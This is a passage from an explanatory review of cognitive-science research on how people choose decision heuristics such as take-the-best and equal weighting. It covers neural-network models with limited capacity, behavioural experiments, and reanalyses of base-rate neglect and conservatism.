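The results depend on the size of the penalty, though, and Binz and colleagues report Gini coefficients for only one positive value of β. With no penalty, ranked cues lead to weighted combinations, and with a high enough penalty they must lead to guessing. Knowing the ranking therefore leads to the single-cue rule only for a range of penalties in between, and the published analysis does not show how wide that range is.

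### Heuristics from costly looking-up

Earlier researchers had derived heuristics from optimality under different assumptions. *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice* (Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths, 2017) puts the cost on acquiring and processing information. Its decision-maker chooses among seven gambles, whose payoffs depend on which of four outcomes occurs. The decision-maker knows the probability of each outcome, but the payoffs are hidden and can only be uncovered one at a time.

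The model treats thinking as a sequence of actions. At every step, the decision-maker either pays a fixed price to uncover another payoff or stops and takes the gamble that looks best so far. Each uncovered payoff updates the estimated expected value of the gamble it belongs to. The best strategy maximises expected winnings minus the total price of uncovering payoffs. Finding it exactly is intractable, so Lieder and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards over thousands of practice problems. They set the price at 3 cents, at which the model uncovers roughly as many payoffs as people did in their experiment.

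A heuristic can be the best strategy when uncovering payoffs costs money. In the low-stakes problems, payoffs ranged from 1 to 25 cents with a standard deviation of about 7 cents, and uncovering one cost 3 cents. If an outcome has a probability of 0.9, uncovering a gamble's payoff for it typically shifts the gamble's expected value by about 6 cents. If the probability is 0.03, the shift is typically about 0.2 cents and can never be large enough to justify the price. When one outcome is much more likely than the others, the best strategy is to look only at the payoffs for that outcome, which is take-the-best with probabilities in place of validities. The model used this strategy in all low-stakes problems of this kind.

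When the outcomes had similar probabilities and the stakes were low, the model guessed in 56 percent of problems and used take-the-best in 20 percent. In the other 24 percent it used a strategy that psychologists had not described before, in which it looked at the most likely outcome for one gamble after another and stopped at the first payoff that was good enough. When payoffs went up to almost 10 dollars, the model uncovered about 24 of the 28 payoffs and used no simple heuristic.

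In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) extended the method to 50 environments that varied the stakes, the price of uncovering a payoff and how much one outcome dominated. They grouped the model's strategies by which payoffs it uncovered and found take-the-best, weighing everything, the 2017 strategy and an extension of it that also checks the second most likely outcome for promising gambles.

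Equal weighting is missing from both lists. Binz and colleagues say that theories of this kind discover one-reason rules easily but "struggle to account for equal weighting heuristics". In this set-up, equal weighting doesn't reduce the number of payoffs to look up, and the model's updating multiplies each payoff by its probability with no added penalty. Ignoring the probabilities would therefore lose accuracy without saving any effort. The method of grouping strategies could not have found equal weighting either, because someone who adds up all the payoffs uncovers the same cells as someone who weights them by probability.

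### Heuristics from extreme priors

Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, start from a learner with no resource limit and change its prior. In the insect example, the biologist's prior had a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, and she gave her three measurements 87 percent of the weight. With a stronger prior, she would give them less: 43 percent with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and less than 1 percent with 0.1. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, the estimate depends only on the prior's assumptions. If the prior is about cue weights and treats all cues alike, the learner weights the cues equally.

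According to Binz and colleagues, this approach has the opposite difficulty from Lieder and colleagues' approach. Equal weighting follows directly from an extreme prior, whereas take-the-best followed only after Parpart and colleagues added a separate decision rule. The contrast may be less sharp than this. In an earlier conference abstract, *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference*, Parpart and the same two colleagues claim to prove that both rules are limits of Bayesian models built from ridge and lasso regression, two standard methods that penalise large weights.

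Parpart and colleagues also report that intermediate priors did better than the extremes in all their simulations, so it is better to give information less weight than to ignore it. They conclude that heuristics perform well because their strong assumptions roughly match the environment, not because they are simple.

BMI is consistent with the account of Parpart and colleagues on accuracy, because a well-trained MI network predicts at least as well on average as a penalised one. The two accounts differ on why anyone would use the heuristic anyway. In BMI, people use it because the better procedure takes too many bits to describe. In their account, the learner has no such reason, and a person who uses a pure heuristic must have a prior far stronger than the one that predicts best. Because β can also be interpreted as the strength of a prior over the network's weights, simulations alone cannot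 show which explanation is right.

BMI has the advantage of producing both heuristics with one training objective, but the approaches differ partly because their tasks differ. Lieder and colleagues give the decision-maker the probabilities and hide the payoffs, while Binz and colleagues show all the cues and hide the weights.

### A simple network with a more capable partner

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, use the same kind of penalty for a broader purpose. Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, habitual process and a slower, more deliberate one. Moskovitz and colleagues model the two as a pair of recurrent networks that receive the same input. The default network proposes an action, and its training penalises description length, as in BMI. The control network has no such penalty, can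 overrule the default, and determines what the model actually does. Training maximises

reward − λ × [length of the default + departure of control from the default]

The departure is the KL divergence between the two networks' choice probabilities, and λ weights both terms. The default network therefore learns a compressed version of the control network's most frequent choices, and the control network incurs a penalty whenever it deviates from the default.

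Moskovitz and colleagues apply the model to the ranked task of Binz and colleagues, and in their own simulations it also used the single-cue rule. These simulations use the same task and the same method of penalising weights, so they show that the result holds in a larger model but are not independent evidence for it. The plot in their paper that contrasts a limited network using one cue with an unlimited network using several is reproduced from the BMI paper, so it is not a replication. They simulate only the single-cue rule here, not equal weighting.

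Moskovitz and colleagues also found that when they lowered the penalty for departing from the default, the control network switched to weighing several cues while the default network kept using one. The networks then diverged more on choices where the model departed from the heuristic. Moskovitz and colleagues connect this to an older experiment in which people relied less on a single cue when using more information brought larger rewards. BMI as trained here has only one network, with a fixed β, and would need a different β for each level of reward. However, Moskovitz and colleagues set the penalty themselves and compared the model with people only qualitatively.

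They also interpret the penalty differently. In their view, a short description is useful because simple procedures carry over better to new tasks, and the brain need not have a fixed storage limit. They support this with simulations in which the penalised model learned new navigation and movement tasks faster than an unpenalised one. If they are right, the single-cue rule could emerge even in a mind with ample storage, which is a serious alternative to explaining it by limited resources.

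### How far the results reach

Binz and colleagues invented the tasks, choosing normally distributed weights, a linear relation between cues and outcomes, four cues and ten trials. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether these choices are fully justified. The number of trials probably matters a great deal, because the penalty for the network's description length counts once per task, while a more accurate strategy reduces prediction loss on every trial. In the invented example with three strategies, at β = 0.01, the single cue had a lower total of loss and penalty than full weighting over ten trials (5.0 against 7.0). Over 100 trials, with the same loss per trial, full weighting would have the lower total (43.0 against 45.5). A person who has more practice with each problem should then rely less on heuristics, even with the same limit.

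Binz and colleagues never simulate the common case in which both the order of the cues and their directions are known. The film viewer, for example, knows both that the rating is the best guide and that a higher rating is better. A network in such an environment could give the cues fixed weights of 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 without learning anything from feedback. That might take hardly more bits than equal weights, so the good strategy that needs the fewest bits there may be neither heuristic. As Binz and colleagues point out, their approach offers no direct way to predict which properties of an environment lead to which strategy, so one has to train a network to find out.

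They also used a single architecture, a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the previous activations it keeps. The number of bits a strategy takes depends on the machine that runs it, so a different strategy could take the fewest bits in another architecture. Binz and colleagues say that the resource-rational argument requires the architecture with the best trade-off between accuracy and effort, which nobody can identify.

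Part of the solution is also built into the model, because the fixed formula that turns the network's weights into a choice has the same linear form as the rule that generates the tasks. The network could therefore find the single-cue rule and equal weighting, but not a strategy that works through the cues in sequence or one that compares a new case with remembered ones.

Binz and colleagues present BMI as the first account of both how people discover strategies and how they select them. The main competing models of selection start with a ready-made list of strategies. In Rieskamp and Otto's model, people learn by trial and error which strategy works best. In Lieder and Griffiths's model, people predict each strategy's speed and accuracy from features of the problem. BMI needs no list, which is an advantage. But each environment had its own network, so no single network chose between the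 single-cue rule and equal weighting.

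## Controlled experiments: do people choose the heuristics the networks predict?

The simulations predict that people who know only the ranking of the cues will decide using one cue, people who know only the cues' directions will add up the cues, and people who know neither will weigh the cues. Binz and colleagues tested these predictions in experiments where every cue was visible and free. This was a demanding setting because most earlier evidence for heuristics came from experiments that made information expensive.

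### The record before 2022

Binz and colleagues review earlier experiments, in some of which participants had to buy the cues. Bröder found in 2000 that more people used take-the-best when cues cost more. In 2003 he kept the price constant and varied the value of the extra information. Most participants used take-the-best when further cues added little and weighed the cues when they added more.

Other experiments require only a small effort to see the cue values, which stay hidden until the participant clicks on or moves the mouse over them. Using this method, Rieskamp and Otto found that participants began by weighing the cues and slowly moved to take-the-best in an environment where the lesser cues together could never outweigh the best one. Mata and colleagues found that older adults chose simple strategies more often than younger adults.

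Memory demands can also make information harder to use. Bröder and Schiffer (2003) classified 72 percent of participants as using take-the-best under high memory load, compared with 56 percent otherwise.

People rarely use take-the-best when all the cues are free and visible. Bergert and Nosofsky found in 2007 that participants gave a single cue more than half of the total weight, but most studies of this kind conclude that people combine cues. Glöckner and Betsch argued that experiments with hidden cues underestimate people's ability to combine them, because uncovering values one at a time interferes with fast, automatic processing. Their own participants combined several cues very quickly when they could see all of them at once.

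People don't always use take-the-best, even when information is expensive. Newell and colleagues (2003) combined large fees with other conditions that favoured it, but few participants followed it fully. Scheibehenne and colleagues reanalysed Rieskamp and Otto's data and found that a mixture of take-the-best and weighing the cues described people's choices better than take-the-best alone, even where take-the-best should have done well.

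Fewer researchers had looked for equal weighting. The most relevant result came from Newell and colleagues (2009), who studied how people learn to predict an outcome from several cues. Participants switched to equal weighting when the experimenters told them the cues' directions. BMI's prediction for known directions therefore had some support before the model existed.

The older studies mostly made cues harder or more expensive to look up or recall. Lieder and colleagues' theory explains these results well because it penalises looking up and recalling cues. BMI penalises the procedure that works out how much each cue counts, so it predicts that people will use heuristics even when cues are free and easy to get.

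### Alien sports

Participants in the BMI experiments predicted which of two aliens would win a sporting contest on an unknown planet. For each contest, they saw four numbers describing each alien, chose the likely winner and then learned who had won. The attributes were abstract so that participants could not use prior knowledge about, say, strength or speed. Each task had ten contests, and the attributes' weights changed between tasks. Each participant did 30 tasks, or 300 choices, which took a median of 26 to 36 minutes depending on the experiment.

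In the first experiment, participants knew that the attributes appeared in order of importance, but not whether a high value was good or bad. In the second, they learned from the instructions that higher values always made an alien more likely to win, but not which attribute mattered most. In the third, they knew neither. Binz and colleagues first ran the third experiment with four attributes, as in the other two. Many participants did little better than guessing, so the researchers reran it with two attributes and treated that version as the main result.

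| What participants knew | Attributes | Participants | Correct choices | Better than chance | Model that described most people best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 4 | 28 | 68.25% | 26 | Single-cue rule (23) |
| Directions | 4 | 24 | 73.85% | 24 | Equal weighting (24) |
| Neither | 2 | 27 | 71.59% | 26 | BMI (22) |
| Neither | 4 | 23 | 57.14% | 14 | BMI (9) |

"Better than chance" here means that a person who guessed would score at least as high less than 5 percent of the time. With 300 choices, the threshold is about 55 or 56 percent correct.

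### How the researchers classified people

The last column of the table comes from a Bayesian model comparison. For each participant, Binz and colleagues calculated how probable each model made that person's 300 choices, and then applied Bayes' rule with every model equally likely beforehand. Models with adjustable parameters have an advantage because the researchers fit them to the person's choices. The comparison corrects for this with the Bayesian information criterion:

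log evidence ≈ log probability of the choices − ½ × (number of fitted parameters) × ln(300)

Each fitted parameter therefore lowers a model's log evidence by 2.85. The heuristics and the ideal observer each have one fitted parameter, the noise σ, and BMI has one, the penalty β.

Suppose a person's choices have a log probability of −170 under the single-cue rule and −176 under the ideal observer. Both models receive the same penalty of 2.85, so the difference stays at 6, and the odds are e⁶, or about 400 to 1, in favour of the single-cue rule. If these are the only two models, the single-cue rule has a posterior probability of 0.998. Binz and colleagues call the evidence decisive when this probability is above 0.99.

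With two models, a posterior of 0.99 requires a difference of 4.6 in log evidence, or about 0.015 per choice over 300 choices. A model that gives the person's actual choices a typical probability of 66 percent will therefore be strongly favoured over one that gives them 65 percent. The comparison can very reliably identify which model is closer to the person's behaviour without showing that either is close.

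The candidates also included random guessing and two models that learn in other ways. One was an ordinary neural network that adjusts its weights during the task. The other uses, on each trial, whichever of the ideal observer, the single-cue rule and equal weighting has the best record so far. The person-by-person comparison in the first two experiments did not include BMI, because its predictions there largely overlap with those of a heuristic, and two near-identical models would split the probability between them.

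### What people did

When participants knew the ranking, the single-cue rule best described 23 of 28, 19 of them decisively. Of the other five, two seemed to be guessing, and equal weighting, the ideal observer and the strategy-choosing model each best described one. When participants knew the directions, equal weighting decisively best described all 24. When they knew neither and saw two attributes, BMI best described 22 of 27, 16 of them decisively, while the ideal observer best described three and equal weighting two.

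This switch is the strongest result in the experiments. The first two experiments used the same aliens, number of attributes and feedback, and differed only in the advance information, yet participants moved from one heuristic to a nearly opposite one. A list of heuristics does not predict this without specifying when people use each one. Rieskamp and Otto's theory that people find the right strategy by trial and error doesn't fit well either. Participants improved within a task as feedback came in, but not between the first task and the thirtieth, and their strategies stayed the same throughout.

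People seem to have kept their heuristic within each task even when evidence for a better strategy was available, as the limited network does. In the simulations, the unlimited network started near a heuristic and moved away from it as feedback accumulated, while the limited network stayed near it. In the first experiment, the single-cue rule predicted people's choices better than the ideal observer did at each of the ten steps, and equal weighting did the same in the second. The strategy-choosing model, which starts with a heuristic and later changes to full weighting, best described only one person in the first experiment and nobody in the second.

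### What the fitted β adds

When Binz and colleagues pooled the participants and added BMI to the comparison, it beat every other model in all three experiments, though for different reasons.

In the first experiment, BMI described 12 of the 28 participants better than the single-cue rule did. The fitted β was lower for these 12 than for the rest. In the model, this means they had more resources and took a second or third attribute into account. This is an advantage over a pure heuristic, which cannot describe someone who relies mostly on one cue. The result also means that the 23 "single-cue" participants include some who probably used more than one.

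In the second experiment, BMI fit 20 of 24 participants better than equal weighting did, but the advantage came from the first choice in each task. After that, the two models did equally well. The researchers' version of equal weighting starts every task with no information about whether a high total is good or bad, so its first choice is a guess. Participants knew from the instructions that high was good, and the BMI network had learned this in training. Building the instructions into equal weighting would probably have removed most of the difference.

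Binz and colleagues also found that people with a higher β, who use a shorter procedure according to the model, decided faster in all three experiments. The rank correlations between β and decision time were −0.42 and −0.36 in the first two. The paper gives the third as 0.37, but the negative test statistic and the text suggest the minus sign is missing.

The correlation between β and response times is an independent check, because the response times were not used to fit β. But BMI predicts it only with the added assumption that a shorter procedure also runs faster in a brain, because a heavily penalised network takes as many steps per choice as an unpenalised one. Carelessness could also produce the correlation. Someone who wants to finish the experiment will answer quickly and erratically, and erratic choices fit a high β, since a heavy enough penalty pushes a network's predictions toward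 50 percent.

### Does the evidence point to limited resources?

The ideal observer was a weak comparison model in the first two experiments, because Binz and colleagues did not give it the ranking of the attributes or their directions. The single-cue rule did use the ranking, since it always relied on the top-ranked attribute. Its better fit could therefore reflect its simplicity, its extra information, or both. A Bayesian learner that used the advance information would start out close to the heuristic, and might have described the participants well without any limit on resources.

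The unlimited network, MI, is that better-informed learner. The researchers include it only as one of seven values of β (β = 0), not as a separate model, and do not report how many participants it described best. Without those numbers, the first two experiments show that people adapt to what they know, but they provide much less evidence about whether a limit explains the form this adaptation takes.

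The third experiment avoids the problem because there was no advance information to withhold. The ideal observer therefore had the right prior, but BMI still described most people better. To find out why, Binz and colleagues asked participants after each task whether a high value on each attribute was good and which attribute mattered more. BMI matched the answers about direction better than the ideal observer did, by a factor of 10²⁴. For the answers about importance, the ratio was 0.41, slightly favoring the ideal observer. BMI thus seems to have captured how people judge whether an attribute counts for or against an option. The researchers add that other factors, which their analysis could not detect, may also contribute.

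This experiment is the least distinctive of the three in other respects. Both BMI and the ideal observer predict that people will weigh the cues, and the many earlier studies with free information lead to the same prediction. BMI's only advantage is that it fits the data more closely.

The results of the four-attribute version fit the theory less well. Only 14 of the 23 participants beat chance, and they did not improve over the ten trials of a task. BMI described nine participants best, only four of them decisively. Equal weighting described six best, although the theory gives no grounds for using it in this environment. The estimated probability that BMI was the most common strategy among people like these was 0.57. Binz and colleagues suggest that people could learn the task with more trials.

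BMI can account for near-chance performance, since a network with a high enough β guesses. But the simulated network that discovered both heuristics, with β = 0.01, still learned to weigh four cues without advance information about them. If β represents a person's resources, one value should explain the same person's single-cue choices when they know the ranking, equal weighting when they know the directions, and near-chance choices when they know neither. The published analysis fits β to each person within one experiment and doesn't check whether the value carries over to another. β is also more flexible than the noise parameter in the other models because it can move the model from careful Bayesian inference to guessing, but the information criterion penalizes both parameters equally.

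The reward may have encouraged shortcuts. Participants got course credit, plus a chance to win a 10-euro voucher if more than 66.6 percent of their choices were correct, with no extra reward for higher accuracy. Average accuracy in the first experiment was 68.25 percent, just above that threshold and within the range of the single-cue rule. Some people may have used one cue because it was accurate enough to qualify for the prize, which is satisficing in Simon's sense, and might have weighed all four for more money. This is plausible because Bröder (2003) found that people used more information when it was worth more.

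The instructions may have had a similar effect. Telling people that the top attribute is the best predictor comes close to telling them to use it, and telling them that higher is always better encourages them to add up the attribute values. This doesn't contradict BMI, which also uses information given in advance, but the simpler theory that people act on whatever the experimenter points out would have made the same predictions in the first two experiments.

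All 102 participants in the four versions were students at the University of Marburg, and most were women in their early twenties. The groups were small, but that matters less because each person made 300 choices and the pattern was consistent. The single-cue rule best described the choices of 23 of 28 participants, which suggests that it would do so for about 64 to 92 percent of similar students. These data don't show whether the results hold for people who are older, less used to tests or working with attributes they know.

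### Later tests with cue validities

In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran large online experiments that tested people's use of heuristics in a more familiar situation. Their system, AutoCog, uses language models to propose theories of human choice, design experiments to tell them apart, recruit participants online and rewrite the theory that does worse. Participants chose between two products rated by several experts and saw how reliable each expert was, so they knew the cues' ranking, directions and validities.

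AutoCog ran ten experiments with yes-or-no ratings, with 25 people in each. The theory that best predicted the ratings raises each validity to a power and uses the result as the cue's weight. With a power of 0, all cues count equally. With a power of 1, a validity of 0.9 counts 1.5 times as much as a validity of 0.6, and with a power of 10 it counts about 58 times as much, which is practically the single-cue rule. The theory treats the two heuristics as ends of one scale, and people can fall anywhere on it. It also predicted the ratings better than a theory in which people switch at random between take-the-best and weighing.

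Ten further experiments used whole-number ratings, such as 4 out of 5. Take-the-best's predictions of the share of people choosing each product were typically off by 36 percentage points. Equal weighting, in a version that counts the cues favouring each option, was typically off by 38 points, and the best new theory by 13. Under that theory, people weigh the cues by validity but care less about a difference between 4 and 5 than about one between 0 and 1.

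Jagadish and colleagues then registered the new theory's predictions before testing new participants. Participants chose as the theory predicted about 63 percent of the time when it disagreed with take-the-best, and 68 percent of the time when it disagreed with equal weighting. The heuristics still correctly predicted a large minority of these choices.

In a companion paper, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran the same system but replaced the participants with Centaur, a language model trained to imitate human choices from 160 psychology experiments. The best resulting theory goes through the cues in order of validity. It can stop at a cue with a relatively large difference, and otherwise adds up the weighted cues. On the ten human experiments with whole-number ratings, its squared error was 0.021, against 0.110 for take-the-best and 0.018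 for the theories found with people. The human data are the same as before, so this is not a second replication, but it does show that a theory in which people sometimes stop at one cue predicts these choices nearly as well as one in which they always weigh every cue.

These studies do not test BMI directly. Participants made their choices without feedback, so they had no weights to learn, and BMI's networks never trained on tasks where the cues' ranking and directions are both known. Weighing the cues may well be the resource-rational strategy in such tasks.

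The results narrow the prediction that people who know the ranking will use a single cue. Participants in the alien experiment knew the attributes' order of importance but not whether a high value was good or bad, which is unusual. Most people know the direction of the cues they use, as the film viewer knows that a higher rating is better. The online experiments suggest that when people know both the order and the direction, most of their choices reflect several cues.

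The errors in this comparison also don't show how many individuals used a heuristic, because AutoCog scores theories on the proportion of a group that picks each option. If half the group used take-the-best and the rest weighed the cues, the proportions would look like a compromise, and a theory with a different power for each person could match them. Binz and colleagues' analysis of the alien experiments does show how many individuals used a heuristic.

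### Memory load and time pressure

Binz and colleagues proposed testing BMI by putting people under cognitive load and by checking whether simpler networks better describe patients with impaired attention or memory. Older findings loosely fit this idea. Besides the memory effect that Bröder and Schiffer found, Newell and colleagues reported in 2007 that people under memory load turned to a simpler way of learning from several cues. But Juslin and colleagues found little sign of one-reason decisions, even under time pressure.

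Recent experiments on resource rationality have manipulated time and difficulty in other tasks. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026), 39 people read texts with a limit of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. With 30 seconds, they read faster than with 90 (192 against 166 words a minute) and skipped more of the words (39 against 31 percent). This experiment limited the time for running a procedure, whereas BMI limits the space for storing one.

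*Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) includes a task in which people pick the dominant colour in an array of circles. Over three experiments, the researchers made simple strategies less and less effective, and the model that best described the participants became more complex each time. Participants had seemed to keep only a summary of what they saw, but they could use much more. Similarly, the single-cue choices in the alien experiment may reflect what the task rewarded rather than the limit of what participants could do.

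An experimenter could separate these explanations by having the same people do the ranking and direction tasks, with and without a memory load and for low and high rewards. If β measures a stable storage limit, each person's β should be about the same in both tasks and barely change with the reward. If it measures effort, it should fall as the reward rises.

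## Reanalysis of earlier human data: probability judgment and exploration

Binz and colleagues designed the alien contests to test their own model. Cognitive scientists have also tested whether limited networks can explain data that other researchers collected for other purposes. The data come from older experiments on how people combine a base rate with new evidence, and on how people choose among options whose payoffs they don't know.

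### Two opposite errors

Suppose 10 percent of a clinic's patients have a certain illness. A test comes back positive for 80 percent of the patients who have it and for 20 percent of those who don't. Out of 100 patients, on average 8 are ill and test positive, and 18 are healthy and test positive. The probability that a patient who tests positive is ill is therefore 8 in 26, or about 31 percent.

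Logarithms turn Bayes' rule into a sum. The prior odds of illness are 1 to 9, and the natural logarithm of 1/9 is −2.20. A positive test is four times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The two add up to −0.81, which again corresponds to 31 percent. Researchers describe people's errors by giving each term a weight:

log posterior odds = αP × log prior odds + αL × log likelihood ratio

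Bayes' rule gives the base rate and the test result a weight of 1 each. Someone who weights the base rate by 0.3 and the test result by 1 answers 67 percent, which is base-rate neglect. Someone who weights the base rate by 1 and the test result by 0.3 shows conservatism, answering 14 percent, which is close to the original 10.

Psychologists have found that people sometimes rely too heavily on prior probabilities and sometimes neglect them. Ward Edwards and his students asked people to imagine 100 bags of poker chips, some mostly red and some mostly blue, and told them the proportions. People saw a few chips from one bag, then estimated the probability of each type of bag by dividing 100 metal washers between two pegs. They consistently revised their initial probabilities too little. In the engineers-and-lawyers experiment, by contrast, Tversky and Kahneman's participants ignored the base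 rate.

The weighted formula can describe either error but doesn't predict which one will occur. Representativeness explains why people neglect base rates, but not why they would underrate evidence, an error called conservatism. One explanation of conservatism was that people think samples vary more than they do. This fails when people see a single chip, because they already know the proportion of red chips in each bag, which is the probability of drawing one. Another explanation was that people avoid extreme answers, but this doesn't account for experiments in which the size of the error changes between conditions while the correct answer stays the same.

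### A network that learns to answer probability questions

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposes a single mechanism for both errors. The mind learns a shortcut from questions to answers, and because its capacity is limited, the shortcut is most accurate for the questions it meets most often. People therefore learn to pay less attention to either the base rates or the evidence, whichever matters less in the questions they usually face.

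Exact Bayesian inference is often too hard to compute. If a patient can have any combination of 30 conditions, a doctor would have to consider more than a billion combinations. Starting again for each patient would also be wasteful, since many patients have similar symptoms. Reusing earlier computation instead is the amortisation that Griffiths and colleagues describe.

Dasgupta and colleagues model the shortcut with a small network. *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019), a dissertation that includes the same study, describes the version for two hypotheses. This version has five inputs: one for the prior, two for the likelihoods, and two for the sample's proportions and size. These feed into a single hidden layer, usually of one unit, and the network outputs the probability of one hypothesis.

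This network is limited by its size. Unlike BMI, it has no recurrent connections and doesn't infer cue weights from feedback, because the question contains all the necessary numbers.

Training minimises the KL divergence between the network's answer and the correct posterior, averaged over the questions it receives. It doesn't require anyone to supply the correct answer. For an answer Q, the divergence splits into two parts:

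KL = Σₕ Q(h) log [Q(h) / (prior of h × likelihood of h)] + log P(data)

The sum on the left uses only the product of prior and likelihood for each hypothesis, which in the clinic is 0.08 for "ill" and 0.18 for "healthy". These products add up to 0.26, and the term on the right is the logarithm of that total. Training can ignore this term because it doesn't depend on the answer. An answer of 50 percent gives a sum of 1.43, and the correct answer of 31 percent gives the minimum, 1.35. Leaving out the total saves almost no work with two hypotheses but nearly all of it with a billion. A person could in principle learn this way without being told the right answer.

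A network with one hidden unit can pass only one number to its output. That would be enough if its inputs were log-odds, because the unit could add them up. But its inputs are probabilities and sample descriptions, and no weighted sum of these always gives the right posterior, so the network has to approximate.

### Comparison with the urn experiments

Dasgupta and colleagues first compared the network with 15 experiments from a meta-analysis by Benjamin, most of them variations on Edwards's poker-chip task. In a typical version, people judge whether a sample came from a mostly red urn or a mostly blue one. With equal priors, Benjamin found that people usually gave the evidence too little weight. They gave it even less weight when the sample was larger or the urns differed more in colour.

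A network with two hidden units, trained on the questions from each experiment plus some random ones, reproduced all three findings. It also gave base rates too little weight when the priors were unequal, as people did. This happens because the small network's answers barely change once the correct log-odds pass about 5 in either direction, which corresponds to more than 99 percent certainty. Large samples and very different urns produce more extreme log-odds, so the network's answers fall further short of the correct ones in those cases.

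Two variations support this explanation. A network with eight hidden units gave almost exactly Bayesian answers, its weight on the evidence was close to 1, and base-rate neglect mostly disappeared. A network with two hidden units, trained on questions whose samples were uninformative 90 percent of the time, gave even flatter answers, with log-odds between about −1 and +1, or probabilities between 27 and 73 percent.

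However, Dasgupta used two hidden units here partly because the results looked more like the human data. Most of the other simulations used only one, and one was enough to capture the main patterns here. The match therefore shows that some small network behaves like people in these tasks, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the network's size.

In an experiment published by Griffin and Tversky in 1992, people were told that a spun coin lands on one side three times out of five, but not which side. They saw results such as 5 heads in 5 spins or 19 heads in 33, and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. The correct probability is 88 percent in both cases, because both results have five more heads than tails. People gave much more weight to the proportion of heads than to the number of spins, with fitted weights of 0.81 and 0.31, when both should be 1. The network's weights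 were 0.67 and 0.48.

The network errs in the same direction as people, but by less. Under the human weights, someone who correctly answered 88 percent after 5 heads in 5 spins would answer about 69 percent after 19 heads in 33, compared with about 80 percent under the network's weights. Dasgupta explains the asymmetry by noting that, in random samples from this coin, the proportion of heads accounts for more of the variation in the correct answer than the sample size does. In the results that Griffin and Tversky chose, sample size accounts for very little of it. A small network therefore does best by relying mainly on the proportion.

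### A prediction tested on new participants

The reanalyses all start from known errors, but Dasgupta and colleagues also derived a new prediction and tested it on 201 people recruited online. Participants saw a wheel of fortune, which selected one of two urns, and a ball drawn from that urn. They then judged which urn the ball came from. The wheel gave the prior, and the mix of colours in the urns determined how informative the ball was.

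For the first eight blocks of ten trials each, one group mostly had to rely on the wheel. The wheel favoured one urn with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9, while the urns were 50 or 60 percent one colour, so the ball's colour was weak evidence of which urn it came from. The other group had a nearly even wheel and urns that were 70 to 90 percent one colour. Both groups then did the same test blocks. If people learn shortcuts from the questions they usually face, the first group should give more weight to the wheel in these blocks and the second more weight to the ball.

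| Weights in the test blocks | People: prior | People: evidence | Network: prior | Network: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After informative priors | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| After informative evidence | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The weights that people and networks gave to the prior and the evidence shifted as predicted. The two groups of people differed clearly in the weight they gave to the evidence (p < .001) and less clearly in the weight they gave to the prior (p = .01).

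The networks shifted much more than people did. In the clinic problem, where the correct answer is 31 percent, the people's weights would give 28 percent after informative priors and 39 percent after informative evidence. The networks' weights would give 19 and 59 percent. The difference may come from experience, since each simulated participant learned mainly from the questions in the experiment, whereas the real participants had a lifetime of experience with other judgments, which limited how much 80 trials could change their weights.

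This experiment is the best evidence for the theory, because two randomly assigned groups practised on different questions and then answered the same kinds of test questions differently. It shows that the usual mix of questions affects the weights. It is weaker evidence that limited capacity is the reason, because Dasgupta doesn't report how a network with eight hidden units would have behaved in the experiment, and people might simply have got into the habit of looking at whichever display had been useful.

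### Cabs, beliefs and a rival explanation

The learning account also bears on an old dispute about when people neglect base rates. In a well-known problem, 85 percent of a city's cabs are Blue and 15 percent are Green. A witness who is right 80 percent of the time says that the cab in an accident was Green. The correct probability that it was Green is 41 percent, but someone who ignores the base rate answers 80 percent. People use the base rate more when they each see versions of the problem with several different base rates than when they each see only one.

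Dasgupta's network shows the same difference. When it was trained on a single base rate, it gave the same answers whether the base rate in a test question was 15 or 85 percent, because training had not taught it to respond to changes in the base rate. When it was trained on both rates, its answers differed, though by less than they should have.

But this differs somewhat from the human error. A network trained only on a base rate of 15 percent has effectively built that number into its answers, so it should do well on the original cab problem, and it fails only if the base rate changes. A person who answers 80 percent to the original problem has left out the base rate altogether. To explain that, the theory needs an assumption about the questions the person met before the experiment, for example that base rates were rarely useful in them. Dasgupta describes the assumption that people have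 seen only the experiment's questions as extreme and meant for illustration.

Earlier experience does matter in an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, who gave people problems such as medical diagnoses. People's answers were close to those given by Bayes' rule when the correct answer was believable given what they knew about the world, and much further off when it wasn't. Dasgupta simulated this by training networks on questions whose answers were mostly high or mostly low. On new questions from the same distribution, the networks' answers had a correlation of 0.78 with the correct ones, compared with 0.14 on questions from the opposite distribution.

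The theory also extends to quantities that aren't yes-or-no. In data from Gershman, 117 people predicted the payoffs of slot machines. The machines' average payoffs were close together for one group and spread out for the other, which made the overall average less useful to the second group. That group revised its predictions more after each payoff, even when an ideal observer would have revised them by the same amount in both groups. A network with two hidden units did this too, although its revisions levelled off where people's continued to grow. A Bayesian model that had to learn the spread of the machines from experience did not reproduce the difference between the groups.

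At least one of the patterns has another explanation. People's probability estimates tend to be too close to 50 percent, and *The Bayesian Sampler* attributes this to sampling. On this account, people imagine a few cases, count how many fit, and adjust the result toward a prior because a small sample is unreliable. If someone imagines 5 cases of an event with a probability of 90 percent, then adjusts by adding one success and one failure to the count, the average estimate is 5.5 out of 7, or 79 percent.

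Zhu and colleagues, who developed this explanation, also found that estimates vary most for events with a probability near 50 percent, as one would expect from small samples. Dasgupta's network produced both effects without drawing any samples. Its estimates were too close to 50 percent, and their variability peaked at a probability of 0.498. A limit on samples and a limit on hidden units therefore both fit the data, which don't favour either one. Dasgupta suggests that the two mechanisms could work together, with the learned shortcut supplying a first guess that sampling refines. If so, people should rely more on the shortcut as they gain experience in a domain, which an experiment could test.

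### Three ways to explore

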